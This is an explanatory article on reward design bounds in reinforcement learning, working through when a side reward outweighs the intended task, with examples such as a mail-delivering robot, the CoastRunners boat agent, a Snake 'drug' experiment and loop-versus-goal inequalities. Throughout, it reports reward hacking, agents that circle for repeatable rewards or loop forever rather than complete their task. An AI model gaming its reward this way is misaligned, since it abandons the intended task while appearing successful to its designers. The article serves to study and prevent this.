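# Reward design bounds: keeping rewards for side effects from outweighing the intended task

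## When does the reward for a side effect outweigh the task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After every step the program receives a number, its reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The program's designers specify its task through the rewards they choose, and it is easy to choose the wrong ones. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them and lose the game.

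Winning is the task there, so the reward for winning is the task reward. The reward for captures is a side reward, meaning the program can earn it through something other than the intended task. Designers have decent reasons for adding side rewards, such as speeding up learning or achieving a second goal, and a small enough side reward does no harm. Reward design bounds are inequalities that specify how small it must be.

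The bounds deal with side effects that earn reward, but "side effect" usually has a wider meaning. artint.info's *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, uses it for anything unintended that follows from an agent's action, such as the coffee that a hurrying delivery robot spills on the carpet. The spill earns the robot no reward, but another robot in the same text is rewarded for cleaning up messes and might earn the most by making them. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend.

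### A robot with a letter to deliver

A robot in a corridor has one letter to deliver to an office ten steps away. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each step, the agent is in some state (here, the robot's distance from the office and the condition of the floor), takes an action (roll forward or polish the floor), receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Delivering the letter gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Rolling forward gives no reward. The designer also wants a clean corridor, so they added a reward of 1 for each step of polishing.

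A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return turns that stream into a single number:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the robot goes straight to the office, its only reward is 100, on the tenth step. With γ = 0.99, the return is 100 × 0.99⁹, or about 91.4.

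That figure is also the value of the starting state under the policy "go straight there", since a state's value is the return expected from it when the agent follows a given policy. A Q-value is the return expected if the agent takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. Polishing once and then leaving for the office has a Q-value of 1 + 0.99 × 91.35, or 91.44. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy. The side reward dominates when the optimal policy pursues it at the task's expense.

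Mathematicians call this kind of set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

In principle, a designer could compute the optimal policy and inspect it, which takes a minute for the corridor. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. With a bound, the designer can check whether the optimal policy favors the side effect over the task without computing the policy.

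### What a reward at every step is worth

Most of the bounds rest on one sum. Suppose that an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and call the return S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term is the same series multiplied by γ, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). A reward of r at every step is therefore worth r/(1 − γ). That is 10 times the single reward when γ = 0.9, 100 times when γ = 0.99, and 1,000 times when γ = 0.999.

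The number 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and people say loosely that an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead. The first 100 steps supply 63 percent of the sum, and later steps supply the rest in shrinking amounts. artint.info's *Decision Processes* also interprets the discount factor as the probability that the agent continues from one step to the next. Under that interpretation, the horizon is the average number of steps the agent gets.

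Without discounting (γ = 1), the sum of a repeated reward has no limit, so even a tiny reward that an agent can collect forever outweighs any single reward.

### Collected once, collected for ever, or paid for later

The harm a side reward can do depends first on whether the reward runs out. Suppose the robot is rewarded for cleaning only when its sensor detects that dirt has been removed, and the room starts with one dirty patch. The optimal policy is to polish the patch and then deliver the letter, which has a return of 91.44, slightly more than the 91.35 for delivering the letter directly. The letter arrives one step later, a delay few designers would mind.

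A reward that the agent can collect only once does serious damage when taking it prevents the agent from completing the task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must choose between two branches. The left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays 200 four steps later, which is worth 200γ⁴ at the fork, where γ is the discount factor. The branches are equal at a γ of about 0.47, so the agent should go left at γ = 0.4, where the later reward is worth 5.12, and right at γ = 0.5, where it is worth 12.5. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 131, and the reward on the left would have to be about 13 times as large to compete.

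Now suppose the sensor also gives a reward of 1 for polishing a floor that is already clean. The robot can collect this reward at every step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while delivering the letter is worth 91.4. The optimal policy is therefore to keep polishing and never deliver the letter, even though the side reward is one hundredth the size of the task reward.

The threshold in this case is (1 − γ) × 91.35, or about 0.91 per step. It is also the threshold above which a single polish is worth a one-step delay, because the robot faces the same choice after each polish. If one polish is worth the delay, so is every later one. A designer who checks only that each detour is short will miss that the robot keeps repeating it.

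The outcome also depends on the discount factor, and in a way that is easy to guess wrong:

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from delivering at once | Return from polishing for ever | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.2 | 2 | Polish |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 38.7 | 10 | Deliver |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 83.4 | 50 | Deliver |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 91.4 | 100 | Polish |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99.1 | 1,000 | Polish |

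With a very short horizon, the reward for the letter is too far off to count. That reward counts almost in full when the horizon is long, but the endless series of small side rewards adds up to even more. Making an agent more far-sighted therefore does not protect the task from a repeatable side reward, and past a certain point it makes the problem worse.

Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to side rewards. Samiei and colleagues tested ten discount factors in small grid worlds. Agents that had to gather scattered items did best with horizons of 16 or 32 steps, while agents in a task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit did best with 128. Raising the mail robot's horizon from 16 to 128 steps to improve learning would also make a previously harmless polishing reward outweigh the task.

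A repeatable side reward can arise even when nobody attaches a reward to a side effect. Sutton and Barto set an exercise on adding the same constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the value of every state rises by the same c/(1 − γ). But in a task with episodes, a positive constant rewards the agent for not finishing. If a designer adds 2 to every reward in the corridor, with the polishing bonus removed and γ = 0.99, a robot that never delivers the letter gets a return of 200, while one that delivers it gets about 110.

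OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case of a repeatable side reward. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that rewards players for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

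The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the reward for the targets had changed the optimal policy itself. OpenAI's post gives neither the points per target nor the discount factor, so the case can't be used to check any bound numerically. It does show how the problem is structured, with a reward that keeps renewing and no reward for progress to offset it.

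*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the race on a small grid. The agent gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as driving laps, so the reward gives no reason to prefer laps. The paper distinguishes the two behaviours with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts net clockwise motion around the track. A separate measure like this is generally necessary, because a high return alone is no evidence that the agent did the task.

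In the corridor example so far, polishing has only delayed the robot. Collecting a side reward often also makes the task harder afterwards. Suppose that polishing leaves the floor wet, so the wheels slip and the trip to the office takes twenty steps instead of ten. One polish followed by delivery is now worth the polishing reward plus 100 × 0.99²⁰, which is 81.8. For a single polish to be worthwhile, the polishing reward would have to exceed 9.6, about ten times the earlier figure. A side effect that makes the rest of the episode harder is therefore partly self-limiting, provided that the agent's horizon is long enough to include the later difficulty.

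The general comparison takes one line. A side action beats the task action when

extra reward now > γ × (value after the task action − value after the side action).

The textbook section *Decision Processes* illustrates both sides of this inequality with a small example. Each weekend, Sam can party or relax. When he is healthy, partying gives a reward of 10 and relaxing gives 7, but partying carries a 30 percent risk of illness, against 5 percent for relaxing. With γ = 0.8, being healthy is worth 35.71 and being sick 23.81. Partying brings 3 extra now, while the added risk lowers the discounted future value by 0.8 × 0.25 × 11.9, or about 2.4, so a healthy Sam should party. Once γ rises above 30/31, a horizon of 31 weekends, he should relax instead. A higher γ helps here because the harm from the side reward comes later.

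Leike and colleagues built a harsher version. Their agent can collect a gold coin worth 50, which ends the episode, and can drink whisky worth 5 on the way. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and drinking makes the agent act at random most of the time. Without discounting, drinking increases the total reward only if it lengthens the journey by fewer than five steps on average and the agent still reaches the gold within the limit of 100 steps. An agent that acts mostly at random will seldom manage that, so the side reward does not dominate. If the whisky were worth 60, more than the gold itself, it could outweigh the task.

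### Conditions for trouble and guarantees of safety

The test for the polishing robot, r/(1 − γ) > 100γ⁹, is a parametric bound, which is an inequality that determines which behaviour is optimal from the reward sizes, the discount factor and features of the environment. Here the feature is the distance to the office, which sets the exponent to 9. Only the ratio between the rewards matters, because multiplying all of them by ten multiplies every return by ten and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

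This bound is exact, so at γ = 0.99 a polishing reward above 0.914 dominates and one below it does not. But the designer needs to know the distance to the office to calculate it, and in a more complicated environment the value of the task is usually unknown. Designers commonly replace the unknown value with the largest or smallest it could be. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) derived "sufficient parametric conditions" this way for a modified game of Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. With this substitution, the test works in only one direction.

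A sufficient condition guarantees a result when it holds, but the result may still occur when it doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), being an elephant is sufficient for Nellie to have a trunk. Learning that Nellie is not an elephant would not settle whether she has one.

Designers can easily make the mistake of assuming that a reward is safe because it doesn't meet a sufficient condition for trouble. Suppose the designer of the mail robot does not know where the office is. Delivery cannot be worth more than 100, so with γ = 0.99, any polishing reward above 1 per step is certain to outweigh it. But a reward below 1 can outweigh it too. At 0.95 per step, polishing forever is worth 95, while delivering the letter ten steps away is worth 91.4, so the robot stays where it is and keeps polishing.

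To guarantee safety, the designer has to compare the opposite extremes, which are the least the task can be worth and the most the side reward can add up to. If the office is known to be never more than twenty steps away, delivery is worth at least 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or 82.6, and any polishing reward below 0.82 per step is safe at every distance in that range. Between 0.83 and 1, neither test is conclusive, and the designer has to measure the corridor or choose a smaller reward.

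Such a guarantee also covers only the side rewards the designer included in the calculation. OpenAI's researchers knew about the targets in CoastRunners, but they had not allowed for a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. A bound calculated from the race course alone would have left out the rewards from that lagoon.

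## What did the Snake experiment derive and find?

In the video game Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a square grid. Each seed the snake eats makes it longer, and running into a wall or its own body ends the game, so the game gets harder as the snake eats. Behzadan and colleagues added a second edible item, called a drug. A seed gives a reward of r_c and makes the snake 1 cell longer. A drug gives k times that reward and makes the snake u cells longer. Nothing else gives a reward. The board always holds one seed and one drug, at random positions.

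The snake's task is to eat seeds, and the drug gives a side reward. The harm comes later, because a snake that has grown by 8 cells has less room to turn and grow.

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) argued in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* that AI systems are becoming too complex for formal analysis of their behaviour, and that researchers should model harmful behaviour as psychological disorders. The Snake experiment was a first test of this proposal, and they chose addiction as the disorder to model.

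### The dopamine model behind the analogy

The model of addiction came from neuroscience. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004, started from temporal-difference learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate V of each state's value and corrects it after every step. When the agent moves from state S to state S′, it computes an error

δ = γ[R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S)

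and adds a fraction of that error to V(S). A positive error means that the step went better than expected. Once the estimate is right, the error is zero and learning stops. Neuroscientists had proposed that short bursts of dopamine carry this error signal in the brain, since dopamine neurons fire at an unexpected reward and stop responding to it once the animal has learned to expect it.

Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything surprising has happened. Redish represented this with an extra quantity D:

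δ = max{ γ[R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D, D }

The estimate grows without limit because the second term inside the braces keeps the error from ever falling below D. If D were only added to the ordinary error, the estimate would settle a little higher and learning would stop there, as if the drug were slightly more rewarding. Redish's simulations used a D of 0.025 and a normal reward of 1. With an example learning rate of 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.0025 to the value of the state before it, so a thousand doses add at least 2.5. A single natural reward of 1 supports a value of at most 1, so the agent eventually chooses the drug over larger rewards.

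The agent in the Snake study has no such term. It uses Q-learning, which moves each Q-value estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The drug's extra reward is part of the reward in this update, so the estimates can come to include it and the error can shrink to zero, for drugs as well as seeds. Behzadan and colleagues analysed an ordinary large reward with delayed harm, although they described their analysis as an extension of Redish's.

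The Snake bound therefore doesn't depend on whether Redish was right about the brain, and the evidence on that is mixed. Redish himself thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. His model predicts that an animal will keep learning about new cues for a drug even when an older cue already predicts it. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reviewed the tests of this prediction. The first, in 2007, went against it, and a later test, in 2014, found the predicted pattern only in the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, recorded from individual dopamine neurons and found similar responses to cues for an opioid and for sugar, although the rats worked harder for the opioid.

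### From two Q-values to two conditions

Suppose that the snake can eat either a drug or a seed on its next move. The Q-values are

Q(drug) = k·r_c + γ·V_drug

Q(seed) = r_c + γ·V_seed

where V_drug and V_seed are the values of the states that follow. Behzadan and colleagues call the agent addicted when eating the drug leaves it worse off afterwards (V_drug < V_seed) and yet has the higher Q-value. They write V_drug as V_seed/l, with l greater than 1. If l is 2, for instance, the drug halves everything the snake can expect to earn later. Putting this into Q(drug) > Q(seed) and rearranging gives

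(k − 1)·r_c > γ·V_seed·(1 − 1/l)

The left side is the extra immediate reward, and the right side is the discounted future value that the drug destroys. This is the previous section's comparison between a side action and a task action, applied to Snake.

The designer chooses k, r_c and γ but does not know V_seed or l. Behzadan and colleagues replaced both with extremes. The factor 1 − 1/l is always below 1, so setting it to 1 covers even a drug that kills the snake. For V_seed they used the highest score the board allows. On an n × n grid, a snake of initial length L₀ can grow by n² − L₀ cells, so it can eat at most that many seeds. The reward r_c then cancels, which leaves

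(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

When this holds, the drug is worth eating no matter how much it harms later play.

The second condition compares a game of nothing but drugs with a game of nothing but seeds. A snake that eats only drugs fills the board after (n² − L₀)/u of them and scores k·r_c·(n² − L₀)/u. A snake that eats only seeds scores r_c·(n² − L₀). The drugs bring in less when

u > k

Behzadan and colleagues present this condition as necessary for the drug to reduce later value. But any drug with u above 1 leaves less room than a seed does, and so less to earn afterwards, even if k is larger than u. The condition actually ensures that the drug is a worse choice than seeds over a whole game, because it gives less reward per cell of growth. It also supports the maximum in the first condition, since with k above u a snake could beat the all-seeds score by eating drugs.

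The immediate gain depends on k and the delayed cost depends on u, while γ determines how much the delayed cost counts at the moment of choice. The first condition does not include u because it assumes the worst possible harm.

### The published example misses its own bound

The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, an initial length of 4 and γ = 0.9. The snake could grow by at most 60 cells, so the first condition requires (k − 1)/0.9 > 60, or k > 55. Behzadan and colleagues tested one drug with k = 1.5 and u = 4 and another with k = 6 and u = 8. They wrote that they chose the second to "satisfy both of the derived conditions". It satisfies u > k but not the first condition, because (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6, less than a tenth of the required 60.

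A k of 6 would have been enough on a 3 × 3 board, where only 5 cells are free. The error may have come from using the board's side length, 8, where the formula calls for its area, 64. The bound would then be 4, which k = 6 exceeds and k = 1.5 does not, as intended. The error remains in the version that Behzadan and colleagues published at a workshop in 2019.

Meeting both conditions on the real board would require an unreasonably strong drug. With k above 55 and u above k, u must be at least 56, so a single dose would make a snake of length 4 fill at least 60 of the 64 cells.

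### Why a much smaller drug reward is enough

The experiments never reached the range that the condition covers. The drugs may still have been strong enough to dominate, because the condition is very loose. It counts all 60 seeds at full value, as if the snake could eat them in a single step, while the agent discounts a reward by a tenth for each step of delay.

If the snake ate a seed at every step forever, which no real game allows, its return would be r_c/(1 − 0.9), or 10·r_c. This is a better upper bound on the return from play without drugs, so any drug with k above 10 is worth more than any such play, even if the drug kills the snake.

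Real seeds are further apart. Two random cells on an 8 × 8 board are about 5.3 steps from each other on average, so one seed every five steps is a fair estimate for a short snake that plays well. If the snake eats a seed now and another every five steps, the return is r_c/(1 − 0.9⁵), or 2.44·r_c. At that pace a k of 2.44 is the break-even point for a drug that ends the game. (If the second seed takes six steps, it is about 2.3.)

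The table gives the value of k above which a drug is worth more than drug-free play, whatever the drug does afterwards. The last two columns account for the board having room for only 60 seeds.

| γ | Published condition | With a seed at every step | With a seed every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.98 | 59.8 | 35.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 19.4 |
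| 1 | 61 | 60 | 60 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 1 barely changes the published condition, but it raises the estimate for realistic play from 2.4 to 60. A designer who relied on the published condition would miss that the discount factor matters more than anything else in the calculation.

The discounted and undiscounted values of a game can be far apart, as a strategy from *AlphaSnake* (Du, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) shows. A snake can win every game of ordinary Snake by following a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed loop that passes through each cell once, because it never runs into itself. With 60 free cells, the next seed is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 60 steps ahead. Filling an 8 × 8 board this way takes about 945 steps on average and earns all 60 seeds, or 1,200 points at the 20 points per seed that Behzadan and colleagues used. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value of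 that perfect game is about 4 points at the start.

How much extra length hurts a snake depends on how it plays. Length doesn't endanger a snake that follows the loop. A drug with u = 8 takes away room for seven more seeds than an ordinary seed would, but that loss comes at the end of the game, hundreds of steps later, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes it negligible. So l is almost exactly 1, and nearly any k above 1 makes the drug the better choice. A clumsy snake is hurt sooner, because its longer body makes a crash likely within the next few dozen steps. The value of l therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as the game, and it changes as the agent learns.

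These figures let us estimate whether each of the two tested drugs was worth eating. At one seed every five steps, the discounted future after eating a seed is worth 1.44·r_c. The drug with k = 1.5 gives 0.5·r_c more than a seed, so it is worth eating if it destroys less than about 35 percent of that future. The drug with k = 6 gives 5·r_c more and is worth eating even if it destroys all of that future. Behzadan and colleagues picked k = 1.5 as the case that need not lead to addiction, but eating the drug may well have been optimal in both settings.

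### What a safe drug would require

A k of 1.5 falls far short of the published condition, but as with the polishing reward, that does not make it safe. To guarantee safety, the designer needs a lower bound on the value of healthy play.

The simplest case is a drug that kills the snake. No two cells on an 8 × 8 board are more than 14 steps apart, so a short snake with a clear path can eat the seed by its fourteenth step. Healthy play is therefore worth at least 0.9¹³·r_c, or about a quarter of the seed's reward, wherever the seed is. If the drug's reward is lower than that, an optimal agent will avoid the drug. If it is between a quarter of the seed's reward and 2.44 times that reward, the optimal choice depends on where the seed is and how quickly more seeds will follow.

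The published derivation doesn't help with this because it assumes that the snake could eat a seed immediately instead of the drug, which overstates the value of healthy play.

A drug that only lengthens the snake is harder to make safe, because the designer would also need to know the least damage it does to later play. For a skilful snake with a short horizon, that damage is close to zero, so however far the designer lowers k, any positive reward will still lead the snake to eat a drug that lies on its way. The designer would have to raise γ, so that the later loss of room matters more, or give the drug no reward at all.

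The snake's growth limits how many drugs it can eat. Each drug with u = 8 uses up eight cells, so the snake can eat only seven or eight of them in a game, whereas the corridor robot could collect its polishing reward indefinitely.

### What the trained agents did

Behzadan and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number, initially 0, for every combination of state and action. The agent chose actions at random with a probability that started at 0.99, and otherwise took the action with the highest stored value. In a baseline setting, the drugs gave no reward and no length (k and u both 0). For each of the three settings, the team trained the agent 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 tests.

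| Setting | k | u | Score | Items eaten in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | Highest | Mostly seeds, with a few drugs by accident |
| Weaker drug | 1.5 | 4 | Lowest in training | Slightly more drugs than seeds |
| Stronger drug | 6 | 8 | Between the two in training | Slightly more drugs than seeds |

The difference between drugs and seeds was not significant in either drug setting. Behzadan and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of bias towards short-term surges of reward. They also suggested that the agents might have settled into a mediocre policy and stopped improving, which more exploration during training might fix.

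The second explanation fits the numbers better. If the snake could have only one of the two items, a drug with k = 6 would be worth more than a seed even if it were 17 steps further away, a distance greater than the board's width and height combined. A drug with k = 1.5 would lose its advantage at 4 steps further away. In the game, the item left behind stays on the board, so the snake may still eat it later. Even so, agents that had learned the right values should have pursued the stronger drug much more eagerly than the weaker one, but the two groups ate drugs and seeds in nearly the same proportions.

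Average returns in training were also low, staying below 200 points, the value of ten seeds, whereas the bound assumes 60 seeds. A drug with k = 6 is worth 120 points, so those agents ate fewer than two drugs per game on average. Even the baseline snakes filled less than a quarter of the board on average. Du and colleagues compared five learning methods for Snake and found average final lengths ranging from 8 to 98 percent of the board, so a weak result is little evidence of how well the game can be played.

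The learning method may be the cause. The snake's head, the seed and the drug can be arranged in about 250,000 ways on this board, not counting the positions of the body. Behzadan and colleagues do not specify which of these details the table recorded. A table that included the whole body could hardly have been filled in 22,000 iterations. If the table left out the body, the agent could not tell a short snake from a long one, so it could not learn the disadvantages of extra length.

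The baseline also differs from the other settings in two ways because its drugs add neither reward nor length. Some of the gap in scores could come from snakes that ate drugs by accident and then had to manage a longer body. A fourth setting, with u = 8 and no reward for the drug, would have separated the two effects.

The experiment showed that agents scored worse when the game contained rewarding drugs that lengthened the snake. It didn't test the derived condition, because no setting met it and because the condition concerns optimal policies, which these agents had probably not learned.

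### A fault in the reward or in the learning?

Behzadan and colleagues define addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward against the agent's core objective of maximising long-term reward. This definition does not fit their mathematics well. If the Q-values are correct and eating the drug has the higher one, then eating it maximises the return that the agent is trained on, including later rewards. The fault is then in the reward rather than the learning, as in CoastRunners.

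Behzadan and colleagues state the agent's objective in Snake as the undiscounted sum of its rewards, but train it with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. With u above k, a perfect player who wanted the highest total score would avoid drugs until the board was nearly full. A perfectly trained agent with γ = 0.9 would eat them early and finish with a lower total. The cause would be the mismatch between the stated objective and the one used in training, rather than a failure of learning, and the designer could correct it by changing the discount factor.

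The economic theory in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) fits this agent better than Redish's does. It treats addiction as the result of a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. Redish contrasted his model with theirs because his agent ends up choosing what is worse by its own measure, which a Snake agent with correct Q-values never does.

The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. If the reward is at fault, changing it should change the behaviour. For example, in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026), agents in a grid world could reach a goal or collect a repeatable bonus on a "drug" tile. Prasad cites Redish for the design, but this bonus is an ordinary reward too. Agents mostly ignored the tile when the bonus was below about 0.05, and spent 50 and 76 percent of their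 time on it at the two largest bonuses. Prasad then trained heavily affected agents further. Time on the tile fell to zero for agents that no longer received the bonus, and stayed at 68 percent for those that did.

Training can also go wrong when the reward is sound. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had artificial needs that grew over time, and they earned reward for relieving them. Some agents could also press a button that reset the needs directly. Metoyer proved that relief can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, while the best routes to the goal returned at least 1.46 on all 200 layouts checked, so ignoring the goal was never optimal. Yet agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

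Metoyer established that learning was at fault by replaying the trained agents and comparing their discounted return, about 0.7, with what a successful route would have earned. The same check would work for Snake, by comparing the returns at γ = 0.9 of an agent trained with drugs and an agent that avoids them when both play the same drug-filled game. If the drug-eater earns more, the reward needs changing, but if it earns less, the agent needs better training, and no adjustment to the bound would have predicted its behavior.

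## How large may a repeatable reward for a side effect be?

The polishing reward in the corridor never runs out, unlike the drugs in Snake. The test for that reward also applies to other loops and goals.

Suppose that an agent can either stay in a loop that pays r at every step, or go to a goal that pays R once and ends the episode. The goal's reward is T steps away, so the agent multiplies it by γ^T. (For the letter in the corridor, T was 9.) Staying is worth r/(1 − γ) and going is worth γ^T·R, so the optimal policy completes the task if

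(1 − γ)·γ^T·R > r

The agent could also loop for n steps and then leave. The return from that plan is a weighted average of the returns from going immediately and staying forever, with weight γⁿ on going and 1 − γⁿ on staying, so it can't beat the better of them. The designer therefore doesn't need to check detours of every length. The exception is a loop that increases the return the agent can get after leaving, for instance if polishing made the wheels roll faster. A short stay could then be better than going immediately or staying forever.

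### Why both short and long horizons fail

In this example, a goal with a reward of 100 is 20 steps away, and a loop gives a reward of 1 per step. The last column of the table lists the left side of the inequality, and r must be less than this value.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from staying | Return from going | Limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 5 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 12.2 | 1.22 |
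| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 | 35.8 | 1.79 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 50 | 66.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 81.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 98.0 | 0.10 |

Going is better only when γ lies between about 0.885 and 0.987, which means an effective horizon of roughly 9 to 77 steps.

The limit, (γ^T − γ^(T+1))·R, is highest where its derivative with respect to γ is zero. This happens when T·γ^(T−1) = (T + 1)·γ^T, so the best γ is T/(T + 1). The effective horizon is then T + 1 steps, just long enough to cover the trip. For T = 20, the best γ is 0.952 and the limit is 1.79. If the loop gives more than about 1.8 per step, no discount factor makes the task worth more than the loop.

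At the best γ, the limit equals R/(T + 1) multiplied by (T/(T + 1))^T. The second factor is close to 0.37 for all but the nearest goals. So no discount factor can keep a side reward from outweighing the task once it exceeds about 37 percent of the task reward spread evenly over the trip. If the goal were 100 steps away instead of 20, the limit would fall to 0.37 per step. When goals are at different distances, the farthest one sets the limit.

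Introductions to the field tend to warn about only one of the two failures. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, explains that too small a γ makes an agent greedy, so a reader might conclude that γ should be as close to 1 as possible.

That conclusion is right when loops only add cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent at position 0 on a line has to reach position 5. Each step costs one more than the position it starts from, so the walk costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also push against the end of the line for ever, at a cost of 1 per step. With γ below about 0.916, staying has a lower discounted cost than walking, so the optimal agent never sets off. Raising γ solves the problem, because the cost of staying grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the loop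 gives a reward, however, raising γ too far makes the agent stay in the loop, as it did for the polishing robot.

A designer can try to avoid the conflict by discounting the two rewards differently. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training language models to reason at length, using one discount factor for the correctness reward and another for a penalty on repeated text. The penalty worked better with a low factor, and the correctness reward worked better with a higher one. With a lower factor for correctness, the models quickly abandoned approaches that did not immediately lead to an answer.

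In the loop example, discount factors of 0.8 for the side reward and 0.99 for the goal would make staying forever worth 5 and going to the goal worth 81.8. This only partly solves the problem, because one more step in the loop still earns 1, while the delay lowers the value of going by only 0.82. At every step, the best plan is therefore to stay once more and then leave. Whether the agent ever leaves depends on how the training method handles that inconsistency.

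### Rarer payments, uncertain goals and repeated tasks

Many loops do not pay at every step. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat had to wait for the targets to reappear. A loop that pays r immediately and then once every c steps is worth r/(1 − γ^c). The goal may also be uncertain. If the agent reaches it with probability q and otherwise gets nothing, going is worth q·γ^T·R. Leaving the loop is then better than staying for ever if

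(1 − γ^c)·γ^T·q·R > r

With γ = 0.99 and the same goal as before, a loop that pays every fifth step can pay up to 4.0 each time, nearly five times the limit for a loop that pays at every step. (The agent may still take the first payment before it leaves, which delays the goal by one step.)

Uncertainty about success makes the task less attractive to the agent. At γ = 0.95, a goal the agent is certain to reach comfortably outweighs a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the agent should stay in the loop if its chance of success is below 56 percent. If it can return to the loop after a failed attempt, it risks less by trying, and the required chance of success falls to 45 percent.

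A long horizon (γ close to 1) makes it easier for the side effect to outweigh the task only when the task is rewarded once and the side effect can be rewarded indefinitely. Suppose instead that each time the agent reaches the goal, a new one appears 20 steps away. The discounted value of this stream of goals is γ^T·R/(1 − γ^(T+1)), which is 430 at γ = 0.99, so the loop's reward would have to exceed 4.3 per step to outweigh the task. As γ approaches 1, this limit rises towards R/(T + 1), or 4.76, the average reward per step from doing the task.

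Training over many episodes does not make a task repeatable in this sense. In the formulation in *Reinforcement Learning*, an episode ends in a state that earns zero reward from then on, so the agent gives no weight to later episodes. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent returns to the start after each success, collects a bonus, and minimises its average cost per step. A loop elsewhere can still have a lower average cost than the task. Increasing the bonus corrects this, but too large a bonus makes a shorter route with a higher total cost optimal, because the agent can then collect the bonus more often.

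### A published bound that omits the delay

Chitra (2025), in *Reasoning without Regret*, derived a maximum reward for language models that reason in steps. The paper's method converts a reward for the final answer into rewards for individual steps, and Chitra wanted to stop the search from circling among rewarded steps without reaching its target. If s₀ is the target state and V*(s₀) is its value under an optimal policy, the condition is

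(1 − γ)(V*(s₀) − ε) > r

where ε is the margin, zero or more, by which looping must fall short of the target's value.

The proof leaves out the factor γ^T for the T steps it takes to reach the target. It compares r/(1 − γ), the value of looping, with V*(s₀), the value the agent can expect once it is at the target. If the target pays 100 and γ is 0.99, the condition with ε = 0 allows any r below 1. At r = 0.9, looping is worth 90, but going to the target from 20 steps away is worth 81.8. The optimal policy is therefore to loop, even though the reward meets the condition.

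The error grows as γ decreases. At γ = 0.8, the condition allows a side reward of almost 20 per step, while the correct limit is 0.23. A designer who relied on the condition would also conclude that lowering γ always makes the task safer, because the condition omits the factor that discounts distant goals. Setting ε to at least (1 − γ^T)·V*(s₀), which is 18.2 at γ = 0.99, would compensate for the delay, but the designer would need to know T.

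The claim's condition can also never hold as written, because Chitra assigns the reward r to a set of states that excludes the target, and zero to all other states. The target's value can then come only from later visits to the rewarded states, so it is at most r/(1 − γ). Fixing this requires giving the target a reward of its own, like the 100 in the example.

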